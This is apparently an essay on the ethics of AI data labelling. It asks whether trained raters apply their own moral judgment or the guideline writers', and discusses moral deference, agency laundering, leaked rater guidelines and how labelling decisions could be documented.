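Coyne proposes a separate process, with its own raters, for each quality the firm cares about. Pharmacists would check doses, a representative panel would take up political questions, and the company would choose the tone. Somebody would still have to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict, and he accepts that this decision raises the same choice among extension, evidence and authority.

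### Knowing more and having the right to decide

Firms often defend their guidelines by pointing out that experts wrote them. Experts can supply facts that other people can check, such as whether the covering is a religious duty, but those facts don't settle how much affectionate teasing a believer should have to put up with.

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know better what should be done may therefore rule. He accepts that some people do know better, and even that some political decisions are better than others. His objection is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's skill. And if one religion were true, its followers would still have no right to govern people who reasonably doubted it.

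Estlund is writing about states, which can jail people. A chatbot company has no such power, and users who dislike its chatbot's sense of humour can usually switch to another. His objection matters more when people can't easily avoid the chatbot, for instance because their child's school or a government office uses it.

Estlund still thinks knowledge matters. His model is the jury, whose verdict people should respect even when it is mistaken, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. People would have little reason to obey a court that tossed a coin. Coyne uses this model to explain how raters could both supply evidence and have authority. A representative panel that heard from a scholar of religion and several believers before voting on the joke would come close to such a jury.

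Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone is an expert on morality itself. In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, David Archard argues that moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already command. Even if philosophers can work out its implications more fully, he thinks autonomy and democracy give philosophers reason not to want others to defer to them. Gordon (2014) rejects Archard's main argument in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!* Dowding calls superior knowledge of what is moral "content expertise" and argues against two accounts that would give people authority for having it.

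Even people who believe in moral experts may hesitate to take their word on moral questions. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* contrasts this with geography. If Luc thinks Sarah knows geography and she tells him that Tartu is in Estonia, he can simply believe her. Taking someone's word in the same way about whether eating meat is wrong seems odd. The paper argues that moral deference looks suspicious for the same reason as deference to a peer, someone no better placed to know than oneself. If that is right, a firm's experts may deserve deference about what the covering means to believers, but much less about whether the joke wrongs believers once everyone knows what the covering means.

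Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, lists other explanations. There may be no moral knowledge, or people may be unable to pass it on by telling others. Relying on others may also damage a person's character, or get in the way of "moral understanding", a grasp of the reasons that make something right or wrong. A rater who has memorised that the head-covering joke is "harmful", without seeing why, will have little idea how to rate a joke about fasting.

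On the other side, Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, points out that people constantly take moral advice and that doing so often seems reasonable. But people can think over a friend's advice and reject it, whereas a rater who rejects a gold label loses a point.

A rater can apply the guideline without believing it, so the philosophers' worries about deference apply less to her than to anyone who later uses the dataset to learn what is harmful. An engineer who trusts a million of these labels may be relying on the moral testimony of a few guideline writers whose names she doesn't know.

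### Changing the guideline, then the raters

A firm could partly measure how far trained raters are proxies for expert values. It could change the guideline while keeping the same kind of raters, then change the raters while keeping the guideline, and compare how many labels change in each case.

For the first half, the firm randomly divides one pool of raters in two, because a person who has learned one guideline can't easily forget it. One half learns that mockery counts whatever its tone, and the other half learns that good-natured teasing doesn't count. For the second half of the test, a new group with different moral views learns one of those guidelines and labels the same jokes. The results for 100 contested jokes might look like this:

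| What changes (invented figures) | Jokes whose majority label changes |
|---|---|
| Nothing: a fresh group of similar raters, same guideline | 6 |
| The guideline | 58 |
| The raters | 11 |
| The raters, when both groups give their own views | 35 |

Six labels change by chance alone. Changing the guideline therefore accounts for about 52 changes and changing the raters for about five, and anyone with these results would have to concede that the raters are largely proxies. The last row is there because the 11 means nothing without it. If the two groups had agreed about the jokes from the start, swapping them would have changed few labels under any guideline. (Own-view labels also vary more by chance, so that row would need a repeat of its own.)

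The firm should choose the two groups by their answers to similar jokes, not only by demographics, because groups that differ in age and income might give nearly the same answers about the joke. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) calls the effects of raters' identity on labels well documented, but they can be small on average. In Li and colleagues' data, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm scores, and 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27.3%, partly because the researchers chose requests that varied widely in severity.

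The choice of guidelines matters just as much. A firm could get whichever answer it wanted by comparing clauses that contradict each other, which would change many labels, or clauses that barely differ, which would change almost none. It would be fairer to compare guidelines that two teams of experts wrote independently. The firm should also run the test with and without its usual screening, since screening would remove most of the people who make the second group different.

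Researchers have done parts of this test. Experiments by Röttger and colleagues, by Wessel and colleagues, and in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) varied the instructions. In the last of these, workers marked the words in a text that seemed important. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) provides a way to analyse the results by dividing the variation in labels among the items, the raters, and the way particular raters respond to particular items. Adding the guideline as another source of variation would allow both halves of the test to be analysed together. No published study appears to have run both halves with trained raters and contested labels.

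A large effect of the guideline would support only the second premise. It would not show whether the guideline reflects its authors' own opinions or the public's, or whether the difference matters.

### If a language model applies the guideline

Suppose a language model matches the gold labels as often as trained raters do, at a fraction of the cost. If the raters were only proxies, they contributed no moral judgment of their own, so replacing them removes none from the process. A firm that feels it would lose something besides accuracy must think its raters did more than apply the designers' judgment.

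The effect of replacing raters with a model depends on the raters' role. A model can supply evidence about doses if it is accurate enough. It can supply evidence about public opinion only as long as someone keeps checking it against real people. Li and colleagues found that safety models still had considerable room for improvement in predicting individuals' harm ratings, even after adapting to each person. When raters serve as an authority, a model can't replace them, however good its answers are, because a panel's authority comes from its members' standing as part of the public.

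Firms already use models this way. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, people choose a set of principles and a model judges which answers comply with them. Coyne reports early studies in which feedback from models did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better. He describes the method as a mixture, because the principles extend the judgment of whoever chose them, but the model's interpretation of them comes from its training text, which may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or both.

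So the model also has discretion over a word like "mocks", and its agreement with the gold labels is weak evidence of how it will use that discretion on jokes that have no set answer. If fifty raters are unsure about a joke, they will probably disagree, and the firm may notice the gap in the guideline. One model will usually give the same answer to the same joke, so the gap is easier to miss. A rater can also tell the designers, without being asked, that a clause is unfair to people like her. A firm that replaces her with a model could have it report unclear cases, but would have to ask believers separately what they think of the rule.

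Coyne describes a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body selects the principles before the model labels anything. The body is chosen to be representative or legitimate in some other way, and the model then applies its judgment instead of the company's. A believer on that body could vote on whether affectionate teasing counts as mockery, which she could not do as a trained rater.

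## Whether the design hides where the moral judgment was made

Company records show whose vote a proxy cast, but a dataset that includes the head-covering joke may contain only the joke and the label "harmful". An engineer who downloads it can't tell whether fifty people judged the joke harmful themselves or applied a sentence that two policy staff had added to a guideline.

Critics who say that the design hides the moral judgment are making roughly this argument:

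1. The people who write the guideline, fix the gold labels and rule on disputes decide whether affectionate teasing is harmful.
2. The company presents the finished labels as human judgment and reports high agreement among raters as a sign of quality.
3. Someone who has only the labels can't recover that decision, or even see that anyone made it.

The critics leave out the raters, who also make moral judgments when a guideline uses a word that is open to interpretation, such as "mocks". That doesn't help the company much, since the engineer now has to check the raters' decisions too to find where the moral judgment was made.

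Not every company presents its labels in this way. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, openly states that the model was aligned partly to the researchers' own preferences. This makes clear to readers that the raters were not an independent public. But an engineer can use labels without reading the paper that came with them, and so may never see such a disclosure.

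The labels contain some clues. Coyne mentions Inverse Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model extracts principles from people's labels. Given enough jokes, it might reveal that the raters counted affectionate teasing as mockery. But several rules can fit the same labels. Suppose a dataset has 400 jokes about religious practices, all told by outsiders and all labelled "harmful". The rule "mockery counts whatever its tone" fits all 400, and so does the same rule with an exemption for believers who joke among themselves. The method also wouldn't show who chose the rule, whom they consulted or which raters objected.

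Engineers who don't know which rule produced a label can also do damage. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, warn against training a model on several datasets that share a set of labels but have incompatible guidelines. If another firm's guideline exempts good-natured teasing, an engineer who merges the two datasets will train the model on contradictory examples of the same label.

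### Why a written guideline helps

Röttger and colleagues argue that guidelines create accountability, which is a good answer to the critics. Guideline authors have to state their belief, with explanations and examples, so other people can "review, challenge and disagree with" it.

If a firm has no guideline and asks fifty raters for their own views, the labels still contain moral judgments, but the judgments belong to fifty anonymous people, none of whom decided the matter. A religious believer who dislikes the result has no written rule to object to. If there is a written clause about mocking religion, she can tell the firm that "mocks" shouldn't cover the jokes her mother tells, and the firm can change the clause or explain why it won't.

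So the critics are wrong if they think that labels without a guideline would be more open. But the believer can challenge the clause only if she can read it, and even then she may need more than the clause:

- **Earlier versions.** Suppose raters labelled 6,000 jokes before the firm added "Mockery counts whatever its tone" and 4,000 afterwards. If the firm publishes only the current text, readers will misunderstand how raters reached most of the labels.
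- **Answers to edge cases.** If a designer exempted jokes among believers in the chat room, she would be complaining about a rule that nobody was applying.
- **Gold labels.** The clause may not mention teasing at all, while the hiring test marks down anyone who lets teasing pass. In that case the designers have settled the question in the test.
- **Rulings.** An expert may have reversed the raters' label on this particular joke.

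A published guideline without these records could even mislead her, because she would think she had seen the whole rule. Röttger and colleagues published the full guidelines, labelled data and code for their own experiment, and described the raters. This is easy for academics working with 200 Twitter posts, but companies have more to lose and their record on publishing such material is mixed.

### Guidelines that outsiders can read

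Anyone can look up the rule on comedy in Google's search-rating guidelines and argue with it. Readers can't learn from the rule how any particular page was rated, but they can find one of Google's moral choices there.

OpenAI has published some of its instructions to InstructGPT's raters, but the requirement that answers be "helpful, truthful, and harmless" reveals very little about what OpenAI considered harmful. Readers would learn much more from the researchers' answers to raters' questions in the shared chat room.

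Other guidelines have become public only because somebody leaked them or left them unprotected. Röttger and colleagues note that in March 2021 a whistleblower shared 300 pages of content guidelines that Facebook's moderators used. Facebook already had public community standards, so its users could read one set of rules while moderators worked from another, much longer document. (Moderators decide what to remove, whereas raters label data, but both apply rules that other people wrote.)

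Guidelines from companies that supply raters to AI laboratories became public in a similar way in 2025. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider reviewed dozens of openly accessible Google Docs in which Scale AI had left confidential training materials for the three companies. The next month, the magazine Inc. found safety guidelines from Surge AI, whose subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech hires contractors to train models such as Anthropic's Claude. According to Futurism, the document covered topics including hate speech, violence, medical advice and sexually explicit content. A second Surge document leaked the same month, according to the article *Surge AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

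Leaked guidelines are a poor substitute for published ones. Outsiders could edit some of Scale's files, so a copy found online might not match what raters had read. Surge took its guidelines offline after Inc. contacted it, and a spokesperson said they were several years old and purely for internal research. Futurism reports that they were last updated in July 2024, only a year before the leak. Both accounts could be true, but a reader can't tell which labels, if any, raters produced using that text. Also, nobody at the company has agreed to answer questions about a leaked document.

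Raters may not see the whole standard either. Kris Yotam's wiki records complaints that DataAnnotation cancelled raters' accounts without explanation. If a firm dropped a rater for letting too many religious jokes pass and didn't tell her why, she would have broken a rule without learning what it was.

Companies can have decent reasons for keeping guidelines private. A list of insults that the rule narrowly allows would help people who want to insult others, and clients may not want competitors to copy their criteria. But a firm could publish the clause without the list, or show the full text to an outside auditor. Google has published its guidelines for more than a decade and still runs its rating programme, so a company can evidently publish its guidelines and keep using them.

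### When the description doesn't match the design

Withholding a guideline is different from misdescribing the labels. Coyne calls a company's public account of its labels "misattribution" if the account contradicts itself or doesn't match how the company collected the labels.

Suppose a firm wants the experience of people who wear the head covering, so it hires several of them as raters, but then settles every disagreement by majority vote. Coyne would call this self-defeat, because the vote removes much of the experience the firm hired them for. It becomes misattribution if the firm's website claims the labels reflect those raters' experience.

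Coyne thinks misattribution is particularly serious because outsiders may believe some of the responsibility has passed to the raters when the company still holds most of it.

Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term from Rubel, Castro and Pham's *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). Someone launders her agency by mixing her own decision with another person's or a machine's so that nobody asks her to explain it, much as a money launderer mixes illegal cash with a shop's legal income to hide where it came from.

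Their main example is a university department chair who wants to abolish phlogiston studies. (Phlogiston is a substance early chemists thought burning things released.) She has the authority to do it herself, but she doesn't want to face her angry colleagues. So she appoints a committee of people she knows agree with her, and when the phlogistologists complain, she says the committee decided.

Rubel and colleagues give five conditions for agency laundering, all of which must hold. The last column applies them to a fictional company that screened and trained its raters to call affectionate teasing harmful, then announced, "Reviewers from 12 countries agreed 94% of the time on which jokes about religion are harmful."

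| Condition | The chair | The company |
|---|---|---|
| She is morally responsible for some area | The curriculum is her job | It controls how its chatbot treats religion |
| She gives someone or something else a causal part in that area | The committee votes | The raters produce the labels |
| She implies that the other party has a morally relevant quality, such as neutrality | The committee looks impartial | The reviewers sound independent and varied |
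| This hides how far she caused the result | Colleagues think the committee decided | Readers think the reviewers decided |
| As a result, she fails to account for it properly | She never explains why she wanted the subject gone | It never explains why affectionate teasing counts |

The company's announcement would mislead people even if every word of it were true, because the reviewers agreed on how to apply a rule that they hadn't chosen. Suppose the company had written instead: "Our policy team decided that mockery counts whatever its tone. Reviewers from 12 countries applied that policy and agreed 94% of the time." The raters, the labels and the agreement would be the same, but the believer would know to ask the policy team about the rule.

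Rubel and colleagues find a similar contrast between two kinds of message that Uber's app sends drivers. One reminds a driver that she is close to her earnings goal, and the other tells her that fares will probably be higher at a certain time. Both prompt her to keep driving. They think Uber launders its agency only through the messages about higher fares, because it's hard to see how the goal reminders hide Uber's part in getting her to drive.

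Agency laundering is wrong even when the result isn't bad because, in their view, being responsible means being open to others' demands for reasons. The chair may be right that the university can do without phlogiston, but her colleagues still can't question her real reasons. A believer might likewise agree that the joke is harmful and still have a fair complaint if the firm's only reason is that its reviewers said so.

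Delegation isn't always laundering, either. Rubel and colleagues imagine a second chair who also expects the committee to abolish the subject, but appoints the committee because she believes the department should be governed democratically. She has to explain only why she appointed the committee. A company that put the question to a representative panel and accepted the answer would be in her position, even if it had guessed the answer beforehand.

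### Whether a known case meets the definition

InstructGPT fails the fourth condition, though it is otherwise a plausible example. OpenAI's researchers were responsible for the model's training, and they gave raters a causal part in it. They preferred raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, which probably tilted the ratings toward their own views. But they were open about whose preferences they used, so it is hard to say that they hid their part in the result.

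Other well-documented projects are also poor examples of hidden moral judgment, for similar reasons. Anthropic's researchers told readers that they had mostly let raters define "harmless", and Coyne treats their chat channel for hard cases as only a minor inconsistency. Google is open about whose view its search guidelines reflect. Coyne warns that misattribution creates a risk of something like agency laundering but doesn't accuse any of these projects of it.

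Rubel and colleagues describe a real case that they think meets all five conditions, though it involves an algorithm instead of raters. In 2017, journalists at ProPublica found that Facebook let advertisers target more than 2,200 people in a category called "Jew hater". Facebook's system suggested further categories to reach a larger audience, and Facebook approved ProPublica's advertisement with minor changes. When the story came out, Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users wrote in their profiles. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had "never intended or anticipated" such a use.

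Rubel and colleagues accept that she was probably telling the truth. They object that Facebook pointed to the algorithm when people wanted to know why the company had built an advertising system with so little human supervision. They don't think Facebook's promise to fix the problem answers this objection, since the promise shows that the problem was within its control. Whether Facebook knew about the risk or was merely careless doesn't matter to them either, because a company can launder whatever degree of responsibility it has.

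A case against a company that uses raters would need the same kind of evidence. It would have to show that the company, when asked why its chatbot treats a religion as it does, pointed to its raters' judgment even though it had largely fixed that judgment itself. The leaks from Scale and Surge aren't evidence of this, because a company can keep its guideline secret and still say plainly that it wrote the rules.

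So the charge of agency laundering is unproven against the projects that outsiders know most about, but these are mostly projects whose designers described their methods in detail. An outsider could catch a company misdescribing its labels only by comparing its public statements with its guidelines, gold labels and rulings, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to publish those.

### Recording which clause a rater applied

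Ruggeri and colleagues propose a remedy that would leave much better records, called "guideline-centred annotation". A rater marks the parts of the guideline that apply to an item and never sees the list of final labels. The designers then use a fixed table to convert each part into a label. For the head-covering joke, a rater might mark the clause about religious practice, which the table would convert into "harmful".

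The table makes one moral choice easy to find. If the firm later decides that mocking a practice is only "rude", it can change one line of the table without paying anyone to label the jokes again. Anyone who compares the two versions can see the change.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on 200 sentences from news articles, using 12 written criteria to separate subjective sentences from objective ones. Two raters chose labels in the ordinary way. Another two recorded only which criteria applied, and the researchers converted their answers into labels.

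The two raters who recorded their criteria chose different ones for 115 sentences. For 66 of these, they still gave the same label, so an ordinary dataset, which records only labels, would have shown all 66 as agreement. By subtraction, the raters gave the same label to 151 sentences in total, and chose different criteria for about 44% of those. Their agreement (α) was 0.46 on labels and 0.29 on criteria for the first half of the sentences, and 0.58 and 0.39 for the second half.

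The pair who used ordinary labels agreed slightly more (0.54 and 0.62). But they reported relying more on their own criteria as the work went on, and they mostly consulted the guideline for difficult sentences. They may have learned the guideline so well that they no longer needed to look at it, but we can't tell from their labels.

Models can also reach the right label for the wrong reason. The researchers trained one to match online comments with the parts of a guideline on sexism. On a test set of 4,000 comments, it correctly flagged 788 of the 970 sexist ones, but for 423 of those, more than half, it picked the wrong part of the guideline. Counting only correct labels would not have shown these errors.

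Raters using this method took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with about 60 for ordinary labels. At $16 an hour, the starting pay for GlobalLogic's generalists, labeling 100 sentences would cost $40 per rater instead of $16. The study had only two raters per method, so it is weak evidence of how raters in general would behave. Deciding whether a sentence is subjective is also much less contentious than deciding whether a joke is harmful.

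The labels would also be hard to hide from raters when the clauses contain moral words. Ruggeri and colleagues keep raters from seeing the labels because they worry that someone might pick a label first and then find a criterion to justify it. They see this risk in an earlier project on antisemitism by Jikeli and colleagues, whose raters recorded both the label and the criterion. But a rater who reads a clause about mocking a protected group can guess that it leads to "harmful". Even if she reports the clause honestly, the record won't show how she understood "mocks".

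The published version of *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2026) states in its summary that people can reuse the data for tasks that rely on the same guidelines. Under this restriction, the firm can turn an existing clause into a new label without further work, but if it rewrites the clause to exempt affectionate teasing, raters will have to look at the jokes again.

### Earlier votes, documentation and outside opinions

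A firm could also release each rater's label from before any discussion or ruling, as Aroyo and colleagues did for their chatbot conversations. Users would then see which jokes divided raters and which way the expert ruled. They would learn much less about jokes that raters would have disputed without training, because the original labels would show little disagreement about them.

Documentation standards call for dataset makers to describe how they produced their data. Röttger and colleagues attach a data statement to their experiment, in the format Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018, and they think detailed guidelines can serve a similar purpose. Governments could also set standards. In April 2024, Chinese authorities circulated a draft national standard on safety in data annotation for generative AI (SAMR and SAC, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2024).

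If raters are mainly applying someone else's rule, documentation that details their age and ethnicity describes the wrong people. Users need at least as much information about the people who wrote the guideline, set the gold labels and made the rulings. Wang and colleagues, for instance, knew the lay raters' ethnic groups but nothing about the experts' backgrounds.

None of these records would show how far the guideline departs from what people think. To estimate that, the firm could have a separate group label some of the same jokes without the guideline, like the own-view group in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. If the trained raters call a joke harmful 95% of the time and the separate group does so 40% of the time, the difference suggests how much selection, training and the guideline together have changed the verdict.

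Röttger and colleagues warn that representing people's views accurately takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. They cite a study by Sap and colleagues that had 641 raters but only 15 items. With 100 randomly chosen people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and with 641 people the margin falls to about 4 points. A firm with a fixed budget would therefore do better to limit the survey to a few contested jokes and ask many people about them.

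The firm must also decide whose views it wants. Röttger and colleagues mention a project in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them. The firm could ask a sample of the general public and a sample of people who wear the covering about the joke, then publish both results. If both groups disagreed with the firm's clause, the firm could still keep it but would have to explain why.

### Following the joke from the clause to the label

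In January, the company's policy team lists the protected groups and writes the clause about mocking them for a religious practice. In February, pilot raters disagree about affectionate teasing, so the team adds "Mockery counts whatever its tone". In March, the designers set the gold labels and reject candidate raters who miss too many. In April, a rater asks in the chat room about jokes that believers tell one another, and a designer answers that those don't count.

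In May, three raters see the joke about how long believers take to leave the house. Two mark it "harmful", and the third marks it "not harmful", noting that it sounds like her aunt. The expert sides with the two, and the joke goes into the dataset labeled only "harmful".

To find each moral choice behind that word, a user would need the following:

| Moral choice | Who made it | What the user would need |
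|---|---|---|
| Which groups and practices to protect | The policy team | The guideline, its authors' roles and a list of the people they consulted |
| Whether affectionate teasing counts | The policy team, after the pilot | Dated versions of the guideline, the pilot votes and the reason for the change |
| Whose moral views are acceptable in a rater | The designers | The gold items, the pass mark and the number of candidates who failed |
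| Whether believers' own jokes are exempt | A designer in the chat room | A log of answers to raters' questions |
| Whether this joke mocks anyone | The raters | Their first labels, the clauses they marked and any notes |
| Whether to uphold the aunt's niece | The expert | The votes before the ruling, the expert's role and the reasons |
| Whether breaking one clause is enough for "harmful" | The designers | The table or formula that converts clauses into labels |

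The company probably has most of this on file, though chat messages and the reasons for rulings are easy to lose. It could publish the guideline and the conversion table, and show only auditors anything that would identify a rater or reveal the test.

Some moral choices won't appear in the files because nobody noticed making them. If no rater had asked about jokes among believers, the policy team might never have thought about them, and raters would have marked the jokes "harmful" under the plain words of the clause. The company would have no version, message or ruling about the jokes to release. It would probably discover that it had made a choice only by showing some of them to people who tell them.
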